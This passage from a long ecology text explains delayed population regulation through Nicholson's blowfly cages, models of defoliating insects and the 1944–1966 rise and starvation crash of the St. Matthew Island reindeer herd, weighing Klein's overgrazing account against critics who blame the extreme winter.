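The classic experimental evidence comes from the Australian entomologist A. J. Nicholson, who kept caged populations of the sheep blowfly *Lucilia cuprina* in the 1950s. He held the room at 25°C, kept the food ration constant and counted the flies, in some cases for nearly two years. Even without seasons or predators, the number of adults rose and fell in a regular cycle of about 35 to 40 days.

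The delay comes from the time the fly takes to develop from egg to adult. Females need protein to make eggs, so they lay few when too many adults share the ration. This doesn't affect the number of adults until the missing eggs would have matured, and by then the population may have fallen so far that the few remaining flies have plenty of protein and lay heavily again.

Changing the amount of food did not change the length of the cycle. The delayed logistic predicts this, because K sets the scale of the population but does not enter rT. Doubling K doubles the peaks and troughs without changing their timing.

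The theoretical ecologist Robert May fitted the equation to Nicholson's counts in the 1970s, using rT = 2.1. At that value a cycle lasts 4.54T, so a 40-day cycle implies a delay of about 9 days. The flies take longer to develop, with published figures for the delay ranging from about 11 days to Ruan's 15.

A better statistical method did not remove the discrepancy. Wang and Cao (2011), in *Estimating Parameters in Delay Differential Equation Models*, estimated all three parameters directly from about a year of counts. They got a delay of 8.78 days, a growth rate of 0.222 a day and a K of about 2,200 flies. These values give an rT of 1.95, well inside the range for lasting cycles, and a cycle length of about 38 days.

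Wang and Cao conclude that the equation fits the data well and that delayed regulation is the basic feature of the flies' dynamics. The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first, because their estimate of the scatter around the curve implies that a typical count differs from the model by a factor of about four. The standard error on the delay is only 0.04 days, although the estimate is at least two days too short. A standard error of this kind is calculated as if the equation were right, so it doesn't account for the delay being in the wrong place.

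In 1980 Gurney, Blythe and Nisbet moved it. Their model follows the sexually mature adults, x:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = P\,x(t-T)\,e^{-x(t-T)/x_0} - \delta x(t)$$

The first term is the number of new adults appearing each day, from eggs laid T days ago. P is the most eggs an adult can contribute per day, counting only those that would survive. The exponential makes each adult lay fewer eggs as the population becomes crowded, and total egg production peaks when the population size is x₀. The last term removes adults at a constant death rate δ.

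This model reproduces the cycles with a delay of 15 days, which matches Ruan's figure for the actual delay. It also reproduces the second burst of reproduction within each cycle, which appears in Nicholson's counts but not in the delayed logistic model. A larger P, a higher death rate or a longer delay makes the swings bigger, and far enough into the unstable range they become irregular.

The two models explain the decline differently. In the delayed logistic, past crowding can push the population down at any speed. In the blowfly model, adults die at their usual rate however crowded they are, and the population collapses because almost no new adults replace them. With the death rate of 0.175 a day that Ruan uses to illustrate the model, the adult population can fall by at most 16% a day. The same total numbers could therefore result from either starving adults or a lack of new adults, and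 only the ages of the animals would distinguish the two.

Nicholson's flies overshot without damaging their food supply. Their ration was strictly a flow, arriving on schedule however many flies there were. The experiment is therefore good evidence that delay alone can cause overshoot, but weak evidence about grazing animals, whose food supply depends on past grazing.

### Insects that strip their leaves

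Many leaf-eating insects have short outbreaks separated by long periods when they are scarce. Ordinary models of a consumer and its resource predict far too much plant damage when used to explain this pattern by food shortage. Abbott and Dwyer (2007), in *Food limitation and insect outbreaks*, counted a plant population as defoliated whenever it was below 75% of its highest recorded abundance. By this measure, plants in the best-known model are defoliated 69 to 92% of the time. In field records, the average was about 11% for the beech caterpillar, 13% for the Douglas fir tussock moth and 44% for the gypsy moth.

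Abbott and Dwyer built four models that move forward one generation at a time. One of them is

$$R_{t+1} = \frac{\lambda R_t e^{-R_t}}{1+N_t}, \qquad N_{t+1} = \omega N_t\frac{R_t}{\beta+R_t}$$

R is the amount of edible plant and N is the number of insects, both in scaled units. The plants multiply by up to λ each generation, but crowding and insect feeding each reduce that growth. The insects multiply by up to ω, and by half of ω when the amount of plant is β.

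These equations contain no T. The lag comes from the yearly steps, since this year's feeding reduces next year's leaves, and from how late the insects respond to shortage. In one of the published runs, λ is 5, ω is 4 and β is 0.2. Without insects, the plant settles at ln 5 = 1.61. At that level the insect population grows 3.6-fold per generation, and it still grows 3.2-fold when half the food is gone. It stops growing only when R drops to β/(ω − 1) = 0.067, about 4% of the insect-free level. By then there are far more insects than the remaining leaves can support.

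After the insects crash, the plants recover within a few generations because hardly anything is eating them. The insects take much longer to recover because they start from tiny numbers. Leaves therefore stay abundant for most of the cycle, even though food shortage ends every outbreak. A biologist who visited in a random year would probably conclude that food shortage played no part in the crashes.

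The models can match the low defoliation rates in the field, but this is a lenient test because the model above gives anything from 16 to 96%, depending on the parameters. Abbott and Dwyer also ran a stricter test on tall goldenrod and the *Trirhabda* beetles that feed on it. They estimated the parameters from small, short-term studies and drew 500 combinations from the range of uncertainty, all of which produced outbreaks. The predicted outbreaks lasted 1.9 to 2.3 years on average, while real ones last one or two growing seasons. Over six generations, the highest predicted density was just under six times the mean, compared with about five times in field data from other studies.

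No long series of beetle counts existed to test the timing of outbreaks. The field data also supported the late response only moderately, since a straight line that doesn't pass through zero described the effect of food on the beetles only somewhat worse than the models' curves did. Overwhelming evidence shows that natural enemies matter for the gypsy moth and the tussock moth, and Abbott and Dwyer offer their models of these moths only as a starting point. The goldenrod case is more persuasive because parasites don't seem to attack the beetles more heavily when the beetles are dense.

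### What a fixed carrying capacity leaves out

In the delayed logistic, K stays the same however far or long the population overshoots, so after every decline the resource base can support as many animals as before. This assumption is reasonable for a cage that gets the same ration every day. It is also tolerable for plants that recover within a few generations, as in the goldenrod models, provided some of the plants survive the crash.

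The delayed logistic poorly describes a herd on slow-growing lichen. In the finite-stock model, K falls as the herd eats, so a herd that crashes may have nothing to recover on. The delayed logistic can't describe a population that ruins its range and dies out, or one that recovers only to a small fraction of what the untouched range could feed. Forsyth and Caley dealt with this limitation by adding a surplus of food that runs out, after which K stays at a lower level.

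The delayed logistic model also cannot describe a sudden die-off in a slow-breeding animal. The population declines at a per-head rate of r[N(t − T)/K − 1], so a low r limits how fast numbers can fall. To lose 90% in one year, the herd with r = 0.3 would need to have numbered about 8.7 times K one lag earlier. A first peak that high requires a lag of more than seven years, and the worst losses would still come a full lag after the peak, when the herd was already declining.

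## The reindeer of St. Matthew Island, 1944 to 1966

The reindeer herd on St. Matthew Island apparently lost nearly all of its 6,000 animals in one winter. Biologists often cite the herd as the standard example of a population that outgrew its food supply, though the record has large gaps. The wildlife biologist David Klein studied the herd on the island in the summers of 1957, 1963 and 1966. The remaining evidence comes from passing visitors, one flight and many bones.

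### The release and the counts

St. Matthew is a narrow, 128-square-mile (332-square-kilometre) strip of tundra and cliffs more than 200 miles from the nearest Alaskan village. During the Second World War, the US Coast Guard ran a radio navigation station there with 19 men, according to the Geophysical Institute's *When Reindeer Paradise Turned to Purgatory*. On 20 August 1944, the Coast Guard released 24 female and 5 male reindeer as an emergency food supply. The men left before the herd was big enough to hunt. Polar bears had disappeared from the island by the end of the 19th century, leaving a vole and the arctic fox as the only native land mammals.

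The main account of what followed is Klein (1968), in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*. His earlier report with his field assistant, Klein and Whisenhant (1958), in *Saint Matthew Island Reindeer-Range Studies*, adds details that the later paper leaves out. Between them they give these numbers:

| Date | Method | Reindeer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1944 | Release | 29 |
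| 1954 | A visitor's minimum estimate | 400–500 |
| 1955 | A visitor's estimate | 700–800 |
| July–August 1957 | Count on foot, plus about 10% | 1,350 |
| Summer 1963 | Count from two helicopters | 6,000 |
| May 1964 | Flight in a Navy plane | None seen |
| August 1965 | Hunters' search on foot | About 40 |
| June–July 1966 | Count on foot, checked from the air | 42 |

The 1957 figure is partly an estimate. Klein and Whisenhant walked the island from southeast to northwest over four days and saw 1,226 reindeer. Because fog hid some animals at the north end, probably mostly large bulls, Klein and Whisenhant added about 10% to the count and rounded. The correction barely changes the average growth rate since the release, which is 34% a year with it and 33% without it.

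In 1963, a survey from two Coast Guard helicopters covered the entire island and counted 6,000 reindeer. That total looks rounded, but an error of 10% either way would only change the average growth since 1957 from 28% a year to 26% or 30%. Over the same period, density rose from 10.5 reindeer per square mile to 46.9. Klein thought that as much as half of the island was bare rock, so the land with plants may have had more than 90 per square mile.

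People had little effect on these numbers. Biologists and Coast Guard crews shot about 105 reindeer between 1957 and 1963, less than 2% of the herd at its peak.

Klein and Whisenhant predicted the crash in 1957. They thought removing the whole herd was desirable, but the fog and the distance made that nearly impossible. They recommended leaving the reindeer alone as an experiment and counting them every year if possible, but no one counted them again for six years.

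### What happened to the lichen

Reindeer eat mostly green plants in summer and rely heavily on lichen in winter. On St. Matthew they could reach their winter food only where the wind kept the ground nearly free of snow. Until 1957 they wintered mainly on two dry flats at the island's southeastern end and the low ridges beside them.

By 1957 the lichen was almost gone from much of this range, although the herd was less than a quarter of its later peak. Klein and Whisenhant judged that the damage had begun at least three or four years earlier, when, by their estimate, the island had only about 500 reindeer. They still found thick patches of lichen at the northwestern end, which the herd hardly used in winter.

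There are no measurements of the lichen from before the release, so Klein used neighbouring Hall Island, which reindeer never reached, as a substitute. The lichen mat there was 8 to 12 cm deep. On the old winter range of St. Matthew in 1963, it seldom exceeded 1 cm, and most of what remained was broken pieces loose on the ground.

The reindeer depleted the lichen by trampling it as well as by grazing. Dry lichen shatters underfoot, and winter winds that often average more than 20 miles an hour carry the pieces away. The species that reindeer like best also shatter most easily. Each animal therefore destroyed more lichen than it ate, and the yearly consumption *a* in the depletion equations would have to include this waste.

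In 1957 Klein and Whisenhant marked out square plots of one metre on each side and mapped the plants in them. Klein (1987), in *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, gives the average ground cover in eight of these plots on the lichen flats:

| Share of ground covered | 1957 | 1963 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichens | 74.4% | 12.7% | 30.5% |
| Sedges | 11.2% | 16.5% | 6.8% |
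| Grasses | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Willows | 9.6% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Mosses | 0.5% | 1.1% | 35.3% |

The first lichen figure makes the range look healthier than it was. Most of this cover was shattered lichen mixed with loose dry moss, according to the 1957 field sheets, so the plots recorded only the end of the lichen's decline.

Fences protected four of the eight plots from grazing, but even if all the lichen that survived to 1963 was in those four, it covered only about 25% of their ground, down from well over half. Unless reindeer got in, something else removed the lichen, most likely wind blowing away pieces that hooves had already broken. If so, the range would have kept losing lichen for some time even if the herd had stopped growing in 1957.

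Sedges and grasses spread once the thick lichen mat that had shaded them and kept seedlings from the soil was gone. Reindeer on other ranges eat these plants in winter after the lichen is gone, so the herd still had some winter food. But between 1957 and 1963, sedges, grasses and willows together gained only about nine percentage points of ground cover in the plots, while lichens lost 62. By 1963 the willows also showed damage from heavy browsing. The summer range was in better condition. The reindeer had cropped the sedge meadows closely, but Klein saw no lasting harm.

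### Smaller reindeer

Klein found that in 1957 the island's female reindeer outweighed those in domestic herds by 24 to 53%, and the males by 46 to 61%. Two large bulls that he and Whisenhant shot that year had three to four inches of fat on the rump. By 1963 the average weight had dropped by 38% for adult females and 43% for adult males, to about that of domestic reindeer. They were small for the island but not emaciated.

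These percentages come from very few animals. Klein and Whisenhant shot twelve reindeer in 1957, and their report lists weights for only two adult cows (245 and 247 pounds) and one adult bull (404 pounds). One unusually heavy bull could account for much of the 43%. Miller and colleagues, who blame the winter for the die-off, also object that Klein gave averages without any measure of variation.

The fall itself is hard to doubt, though, because the 1963 animals also had smaller skeletons for their age, and bone size reflects how well an animal ate while it was growing. Their stomach contents were also much less nutritious than the plants Klein picked from the same range, as expected if the animals were competing for the best plants. In 1966, with almost no reindeer left, the stomach contents had more protein and less fibre.

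The reindeer's smaller bodies are less clear evidence about the winter range. Klein argued that winter food limits how many reindeer a northern range can carry, while the quality of summer food determines how large each one grows. On that view, the lost weight is evidence of crowding on the summer meadows, so the evidence for a winter shortage has to come from the lichen.

### Dating a die-off that nobody saw

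On 18 May 1964 a Navy reconnaissance plane flew over St. Matthew so that biologists could photograph and count the herd. They saw no reindeer, but assumed they had missed them because the plane was fast and the pilot didn't want to fly low over the mountains.

Klein tried to visit in 1965 but couldn't arrange transport. That August, Coast Guard men went ashore to hunt and searched the island for three days in unusually clear weather. They found one group of about 40 reindeer. Skeletons lay everywhere, bleached and with no hide or flesh left.

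Klein concluded that the herd had died in the winter of 1963–64. Carcasses from the following winter would have been only a few months old when the hunters arrived, and probably not so clean. When he returned in 1966, moss was growing on many of the bones. Lush plants that need a lot of nitrogen grew around them and had clearly been there for more than one season.

Klein estimated the month of the die-off from the bones of unborn calves. Four dead females had carried fetuses between 380 and 480 mm long. Another biologist had measured fetuses from reindeer shot on St. Paul Island in 1963, which were 203 to 229 mm long on 19 January and 305 to 381 mm on 15 February. At that growth rate, nearly 5 mm a day, a typical fetus would reach 380 mm around 23 February and 480 mm in mid-March, which agrees with Klein's estimate of late February and March. Four females are a small sample from a herd of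 thousands, and starving mothers may carry smaller calves, in which case they died somewhat later. Skeletons often lay in groups of ten or more, as if whole bands had bedded down and died within a short time.

 

Every long bone Klein opened to check for marrow fat was hollow, which showed that the animals had starved. Plant remains among the skeletons suggested that crowberry, a low evergreen shrub, was the only food the herd could still find in any quantity. Disease is an unlikely alternative explanation, since three of the 15 reindeer he examined in 1963 had lungworms and none was badly infected. Biologists still disagree about whether the loss of lichen or deep snow caused the starvation.

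### Why the survivors died out

The 42 reindeer alive in 1966 included no calves or yearlings. Klein's party shot ten of them for study, and the youngest was just over four years old. Scars on the females' ovaries suggested that they had ovulated several times since the die-off without conceiving. Neither hunger nor crowding explains this, since the females were heavier than those of 1963 and so few reindeer remained.

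The most likely explanation is that the 42 survivors had no fertile male. Only one of the ten was male, and he was light, with antlers smaller than the average female's. Klein saw no other males among the remaining 32, though he allowed that small antlers might have hidden one. Of the skeletons from animals over a year old that he could sex, 41% were male, so about 17 of the 42 survivors should have been male if both sexes had survived equally well. Klein suggested that breeding males are more likely to die in a hard winter, and that the only male left was therefore one that didn't breed. In 1968 he wrote that this male "may not have been reproductively active", but by 1987 he was calling him infertile.

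Because the party had shot the only known male, the herd had no apparent way to recover after 1966. Klein writes that the last reindeer is believed to have died in 1982, while the U.S. Geological Survey's *The Rise and Fall of St. Matthew Reindeer* dates the last female's death to 1981. Since no reindeer were born after the die-off, she must have been at least 18.

The extinction was therefore a separate event from the crash, and it is poor evidence that the range could no longer feed reindeer. Klein and Shulski (2011), in *The Role of Lichens, Reindeer, and Climate in Ecosystem Change*, report that lichen had almost disappeared from St. Paul Island by 1942. Yet 31 reindeer released there in 1951 had grown to about 700 by 1962, an increase of 33% a year. The St. Matthew herd had grown no faster on a range that had never been grazed by reindeer. St. Paul lies farther south and grows more green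 plants, so the St. Matthew herd might not have done as well after its crash, but a few fertile bulls could have made a great difference to it.

### The slow return of the lichen

When Klein returned in 1985, lichen covered 31% of the ground in his plots, but its weight had recovered much less. The new growth was 18 mm deep, compared with 75 mm on Hall Island, and weighed 35 grams per square metre, or 6% of Hall Island's 550. Most of it was a brown lichen that reindeer don't much like, and moss had taken over a third of the ground. Klein and Shulski found that lichen weight had reached only 12% of the Hall Island figure by 2005.

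Earlier studies in Alaska, Sweden and the Soviet Union had estimated that lichens take 30 to 50 years to recover from heavy grazing. Klein and Shulski attribute part of the delay on St. Matthew to a warmer, drier climate with less fog. Lichens have no roots and take their water from the air, so they stop growing when they dry out.

The lichen's recovery from 6% to 12% of the Hall Island level in 20 years corresponds to a regrowth rate *c* of about 0.038 a year in the logistic equation for self-renewing food. The herd had grown about seven times as fast, at 0.28, or by a third every year. At a *c* of 0.038, the lichen would reach half of the Hall Island level around 2057 and 90% around 2115, and could replace at most about 1% of its full stock each year. Lichen may have grown faster in the foggier climate of the 1940s, but it would have needed to grow several times faster to keep up with the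 reindeer, so in practice they were eating a fixed stock.

### The carrying capacity of 1,670

Accounts of St. Matthew often say that the island could support about 1,670 reindeer, which would mean the herd overshot by a factor of 3.6. The caption of a Wikimedia graph, *St. Matthew Island Reindeer Population*, attributes the number to "recent estimates" based on the island's size and cites Klein's 1968 paper. Klein gives no such total, but he quotes a grazing density of 13 reindeer per square mile, which another researcher had proposed in 1951 for the lichen woodland of Labrador, in eastern Canada. The number almost certainly comes from multiplying that density, equal to 5.02 per square kilometre, by the island's area of 332 square kilometres, which gives 1,667.

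If so, nobody measured it on St. Matthew. It applies a density from a wooded region to a treeless island, and counts every square mile as pasture, including the bare rock. Klein also quotes other densities, and the answer changes a good deal with the choice:

| Density used | Per square mile | Whole island | Half the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador lichen woodland | 13 | 1,660 | 830 |
| Alaskan range, 1929 maximum | 16–18 | 2,050–2,300 | 1,020–1,150 |
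| Spring and summer range, fenced reindeer | 107 | 13,700 | 6,850 |

The first two rows presumably refer to winter range, which covered only part of the vegetated land. The figure of 1,670 looks too high for a herd living on lichen, because the winter flats were deteriorating when the island had about 500 reindeer. It may be too low as a limit based on all food, since the herd more than quadrupled after 1957 while eating sedges, grasses and willows. A proper estimate would require measuring how much of those plants the reindeer could reach in an ordinary winter, which no one did before the herd was gone.

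## Whether hunger or a hard winter killed the St. Matthew herd

Klein and his main critics agree that the reindeer had destroyed most of their lichen before they starved. They disagree about whether the loss of lichen mattered in the winter of 1963–64. If snow and ice had put every plant out of reach, a herd on untouched range would have starved too.

### Klein's four causes

Klein blamed the crash on four causes acting together. The herd had overgrazed the lichens, and too many animals were competing for what remained. They entered the winter in poor condition because they had also competed for the best summer plants. Then extreme weather, above all deep snow, cut them off from much of the food that was left. The first three causes all follow from the size of the herd.

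Miller and colleagues object that Klein's explanation doesn't identify which factor caused the crash, and that other biologists have cited St. Matthew as an example of crowding destroying a herd. In a 2005 reanalysis of Klein's data, they make four main claims: births had not fallen before the crash, the herd was still growing by 28% a year, a food shortage would have caused a decline over several years, and caribou in the Canadian Arctic have crashed at very low densities. They conclude that the herd would not have crashed that year without the extreme winter, and that the winter would have caused a crash even if lichen had still been abundant.

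### Calves and yearlings

In 1968 Klein reported that the number of calves per 100 adult females had dropped from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963. He wrote that the 1957 figure came from a sample of 910 reindeer, but Miller and colleagues show that it couldn't have, because that sample has no separate count of cows. The figure almost certainly came from a smaller sample of 219, which contained 75 calves and 99 cows. In his first report, Klein had considered the smaller sample biased and had not used it to calculate a calf ratio.

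The larger sample contained 267 calves, and the other 643 animals were cows and yearlings. If the ratio of cows to yearlings was the same as in the small sample (99 to 45), about 442 of them were cows, which gives 60 calves per 100 cows. Klein's 1957 estimate for the whole herd, 280 calves and 470 cows, gives the same ratio. The correction is sound, and it removes the evidence that births had fallen.

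The yearlings are harder to interpret:

| Source of the ratio | Calves per 100 cows | Yearlings per 100 cows |
|---|---|---|
| 1957, as published in 1968 | 75 | 45 |
| 1957, corrected | 60 | 40 |
| Summer 1963, living animals | 60 | 26 |
| Winter 1963–64, skeletons | 56 | 65 |

Yearlings are calves that survived their first winter, so their numbers reflect winter food more directly than births do. Miller and colleagues doubt the yearling figure of 26 because the skeletons give 65. They suggest the true figure is between the two, and point out that the average, 46, is close to the 1957 figure.

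But 46 yearlings per 100 cows is close to the highest ratio possible in a herd growing as they describe. If the number of cows rose by 28% a year, there were 78 cows in 1962 for every 100 in 1963. At 60 calves per 100 cows, those 78 had 47 calves. A ratio of 46 would mean that nearly every calf survived, and a ratio of 65 would require at least 83 calves per 100 cows in 1962. The live count of 26 implies that about 55% of the calves survived their first year. The same method gives about 85% for 1957.

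The live count is also uncertain. Klein warned that observers could tell yearlings from adult cows only under the best conditions. If one in ten of the "cows" in 1963 was a yearling, the true ratio was 40, the same as in 1957. In that case, births per cow had not fallen, but first-winter survival may have fallen.

Miller and colleagues also say that two 1963 calves were pregnant, which would suggest that food was not very short. Klein reported more tentatively that two females older than one year may have conceived as calves, because they had as many ovarian scars from past pregnancies as years of age. Any such conceptions happened in earlier years, and Klein allowed that he might have misread the scars or the ages.

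There is little evidence for Klein's claim that the reindeer were in poor condition going into the winter. Nobody examined a reindeer between the summer of 1963 and the die-off. One of the cows Klein shot that summer had abundant fat, and the stomach contents were 16 to 21% protein, which Miller and colleagues consider adequate for breeding. The animals' smaller bodies show that they had grown less well, but not how much fat they carried in November.

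### Growth up to the last summer

The herd grew by an average of 28% a year between the counts of 1957 and 1963, down from 34% before 1957. Miller and colleagues argue that this drop doesn't necessarily mean growth slowed after 1957. The founders were mostly female, so the herd could have grown by as much as 83% in its first year and 68% in its second. Steady growth of 28% a year from then on would produce both the 1957 and 1963 counts. The early rates assume that every female bred and no animal died, but some early spurt is plausible.

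A six-year average is weak evidence of how fast the herd grew in the sixth year, though. A herd growing by 34% for four years and then by 17% for two would also have reached about 6,000. Klein estimated 17% growth for 1963, apparently by dividing the 26 yearlings by 157 adults (100 cows and the 57 bulls he assumed went with them). The evidence that growth had slowed therefore depends on the same doubtful yearling count.

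Fast growth also doesn't show that the food supply was secure. The insects in Abbott and Dwyer's model multiply almost as fast with half their food gone. A herd that had plenty to eat in ordinary winters could keep growing until the first winter when it couldn't get enough food.

### Caribou that crashed without crowding

The best evidence that weather alone can cause a crash comes from the Peary caribou of Canada's High Arctic islands. *Long-Term Control of Peary Caribou Numbers* (Miller and Barry 2009) compiles surveys of five islands with a combined area of 19,143 square kilometres. The last row gives St. Matthew for comparison.

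| Winter | Animals before | Per 100 km² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–74 | 797 | 4.2 | 67% |
| 1994–95 | 3,155 | 16.5 | 33% |
| 1995–96 | 2,100 | 11.0 | 78% |
| 1996–97 | 452 | 2.4 | 83% |
| St. Matthew, 1963–64 | 6,000 | 1,807 | 99% |

Miller and Gunn (2003), in *Status, population fluctuations and ecological relationships of Peary caribou*, explain that the caribou starved because snow and ice covered their food. They estimate that even the largest herds ever recorded on these islands needed only about 1% of each year's plant growth. COSEWIC, the committee that assesses endangered wildlife in Canada, also says that the food supply made no significant contribution to the declines, but it cites Miller and Gunn for this, so its statement is not independent support.

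Miller and colleagues list six such crashes, with losses of 30 to 83%. Five began at densities below 0.2 caribou per square kilometre. The sixth density, for Melville Island, is given as 0.81. This is probably a misprint for 0.081, since 0.81 would mean 34,000 caribou there.

Caribou per square kilometre may be the wrong measure in a bad winter, when the animals have to crowd onto whatever ground is still exposed. Miller and Barry think barren, windswept polar desert matters most at such times. The polar desert on the five islands produces about 3.8 million kilograms of plants a year. The 3,155 caribou of 1994 would have needed 2.3 million kilograms to live there for a year, so they could have run short of food. Gunn, Miller and Barry (2003), in *Conservation of erupting ungulate populations on islands*, likewise say they can't completely rule out competition during these periods. But competition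 can't explain the worst winter, 1996–97, when the remaining 452 caribou would have needed less than a tenth of what the polar desert produces. The losses also got worse as the herd shrank, although less crowding should have reduced them.

Still, crowding may have contributed to the St. Matthew crash, even though caribou can crash without it. Miller and colleagues say the two cases aren't directly comparable because the High Arctic has a more severe climate, wolves, and sea ice that caribou can cross to leave. Even in the worst winter, 17% of Peary caribou survived, compared with 0.7% of the St. Matthew herd. *Rain on Snow* describes a severe icing event on Banks Island in 2003 that killed about 20,000 musk-oxen, a quarter of the herd. If weather alone explains the St. Matthew crash, the winter there was far deadlier than any of these.

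### The winter of 1963–64

Nobody recorded the weather on St. Matthew that winter. Klein used stations on St. Paul and Nunivak, each about 250 miles away. The greatest snow depths on the ground, in inches, were:

| Station | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunivak | 31 | 42 | 47 | 48 |
| St. Paul | not given | 33 | 32 | 27 |

Each of these depths was a record for that month at that station. February was also the coldest in 20 years on Nunivak and the second coldest on St. Paul. St. Matthew's winters are usually milder than Nunivak's but colder and snowier than St. Paul's.

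The only direct observation from St. Matthew comes from the Navy flight in May 1964, when snow still covered the island except for small bare patches on windswept ridges and south-facing slopes.

Klein later worked with two climatologists, Martha Shulski and John Walsh, to reconstruct the winter from St. Paul's records and a computer reanalysis of the region's weather. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* summarises their 2009 article. They found almost constant windstorms in February and March 1964. The wind chill stayed below −40°F for a week in early February and reached −71.5°F on 13 March. The storms fit Klein's dating of the die-off.

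Published figures for St. Paul's total snowfall disagree. Miller and colleagues give 2.6 metres, while the Geophysical Institute gives 140 inches, or about 3.6 metres. *Mysterious Collapse of Reindeer Blamed on Freak Storms* (Burgess, 2010), a reposted WIRED report, puts the snowfall more than six and a half feet above normal. Klein and Shulski give the normal as 145 centimetres, so the total would be at least 3.4 metres, which agrees better with the higher figure.

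Ice may have mattered more than the amount of snow, because reindeer can dig through loose snow but not through a thick crust. Miller and colleagues note that St. Paul's average daily high fell below freezing only from January to March, so rain or a thaw could have formed ice in any month. They add that nobody knows, or ever will, whether this happened on St. Matthew. The 2009 article mentions hard crusts, but nobody was on the island to examine the snow.

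The reconstruction strengthened the case for an extraordinary winter, but Klein still did not attribute the die-off to weather alone. He and his co-authors wrote that snow and crusts had cut the herd off from "already depleted food resources". In a separate 2009 paper, Klein and Shulski described the die-off as "exacerbated by extreme weather".

### How lost lichen could make a winter lethal

Miller and colleagues are probably right that depletion alone would have taken years to destroy the herd, as it does in Huzimura and Matsuyama's model of St. Paul. The argument depends on the St. Matthew herd having died in a single winter. The state of the bones supports this, although Gunn and colleagues allow for two winters.

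Klein, however, blamed depletion and snow together, and together they could kill a herd in one winter. Suppose an untouched range has enough winter food within reach for 12,000 reindeer, and the same range after heavy grazing has enough for 7,000. A herd of 6,000 lives on it. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two causes interact:

| Share of the food still within reach | Untouched range feeds | Depleted range feeds |
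|---|---|---|
| All | 12,000 | 7,000 |
| Half | 6,000 | 3,500 |
| 2% | 240 | 140 |

In an ordinary winter, the herd has enough food on either range, so births and survival show no sign of the depletion. When snow covers half the food, the untouched range still has just enough for the whole herd, but the depleted range has enough for only 58% of the animals. If they share it roughly equally, each gets 58% of what it needs, and a long winter could kill nearly all of them instead of 42%. The herd can therefore crash without years of decline beforehand. But if only 2% of the food is within reach, the lost lichen makes little difference, because almost the whole herd dies on either range.

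Thin lichen also makes digging less worthwhile. Miller and colleagues say that reindeer starve when foraging uses more energy than it provides. That balance depends on both the depth of the snow and the amount of food under it. A hole dug to the thick lichen mat on Hall Island would have supplied far more food than one dug to the thin layer of fragments on St. Matthew.

This answers Miller and colleagues' claim that crowding and food shortage could not have been necessary for a one-winter crash, but it doesn't show that they were necessary on St. Matthew. Miller and colleagues accept that the condition of the food supply may have contributed somewhat, at least by bringing on the first deaths sooner.

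Herd size also matters more in their account than they acknowledge. They argue that the severity and length of the bad conditions determined how many animals could survive. If the reindeer could reach only enough food for about 40 animals, a herd of 6,000 would lose 99% but a herd of 100 would lose 60%. The death rate would then depend on the herd's density. To rule out this density dependence, they would have to show that the winter would have killed the same proportion of a small herd.

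### The herds on St. Paul and Nunivak

Small herds elsewhere survived that winter. Klein reported good survival on St. Paul and considerable losses, but no large die-off, on Nunivak. Both islands had their deepest snow on record, so he concluded that weather could not have been the only cause of the crash on St. Matthew.

The St. Paul herd, which numbered about 700 in 1962, was much less crowded. Miller and colleagues say it lost about 40% the following winter. That would leave around 420 animals, or four per square kilometre, compared with 18 on St. Matthew.

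The loss in 1962–63 complicates the comparison. Miller and colleagues treat it as another crash at moderate density. But it may also have removed the weakest animals and left more food for the rest, so that the survivors were unusually well placed for the next winter. If more food per animal helped them, herd size did matter. Hunting may also explain some of the loss. Biologists measured unborn calves from reindeer shot on St. Paul in January and February 1963, and Klein and Shulski say that large control harvests caused some of the herd's declines.

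The St. Paul herd is also evidence that lichen isn't essential. A plant ecologist found the island's lichen still severely overused in 1952, yet the herd survived record snow in 1964. The reindeer had turned to sea grass in winter after the lichen declined. Gunn and colleagues describe reindeer on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago north of Norway, that began eating more moss and kept breeding and surviving well. But few grasses on St. Matthew grow taller than 30 centimetres, so snow as deep as St. Paul's would have buried nearly all of them wherever it didn't blow away.

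Nunivak is a better match for the weather, since its snow was deeper and its winters are usually harsher than St. Matthew's. But Klein doesn't say how crowded Nunivak's herd was or how much food it had. The two islands show that the regional winter was survivable, but not whether St. Matthew had worse ice or storms.

### Cause, contributor or bystander

Food depletion probably contributed to the crash. If it were the only cause, it would have had to kill thousands of reindeer in a few weeks, though herds that run short of food normally decline over years, and the record snow at the time would have been a coincidence. The weather was almost certainly necessary for a crash that winter.

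It is harder to rule out that lichen depletion had little to do with the deaths. If ice had sealed even the windswept ridges, thick lichen underneath would have saved very few animals. But the crowberry among the stomach remains suggests that the dying reindeer could still reach some ground and found little else to eat there. This evidence is suggestive at best, because crowberry may have decayed more slowly than other food in the two years before the remains were collected, or it may have grown on ridges that never had much lichen.

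Smaller herds on the other islands survived, which also suggests that crowding contributed, though mainly to the scale of the loss. A herd of 1,000 on good lichen might have lost many animals that winter, but a 99% loss is harder to explain without the large herd and the overgrazed range.

No measurement compares how much food a reindeer could have reached in a day on windswept ground on St. Matthew and on Hall Island in February 1964. Hall Island had thick lichen and presumably almost the same weather. If hard snow or ice had put that lichen out of reach too, the winter alone would explain the crash. If reindeer could have dug down to enough of it to live, the St. Matthew herd could have survived the winter had it not already grazed down its own island.

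## How often introduced herbivores overshoot

St. Matthew is a single island, and biologists still disagree about what killed its herd. To show that introduced herbivores generally outgrow their food, researchers need to study many herds, including some that never collapsed.

### The four stages

The American conservationist Aldo Leopold described irruptions of deer in 1943. The ecologists Thane Riney, in 1964, and Graeme Caughley, in 1970, developed the idea into what is now the standard account, the Riney–Caughley model. It has four stages:

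1. The herd arrives on a range full of uneaten food and grows at close to its maximum rate.
2. It passes the number that the range can support lastingly, and growth slows as the effects of crowding catch up.
3. Numbers fall steeply.
4. The herd settles at a carrying capacity below its peak, because the food that had built up before it came is gone.

Caughley tested the idea on the Himalayan tahr, a wild goat released in New Zealand's Southern Alps in 1904. As Gunn and colleagues recount, the females' fertility, the survival of the young and the animals' fat reserves all changed as the population rose, levelled off and declined. The grass tussocks shrank during the last two stages. The decline took nearly a decade, and Caughley thought it began because more animals died, not because fewer were born.

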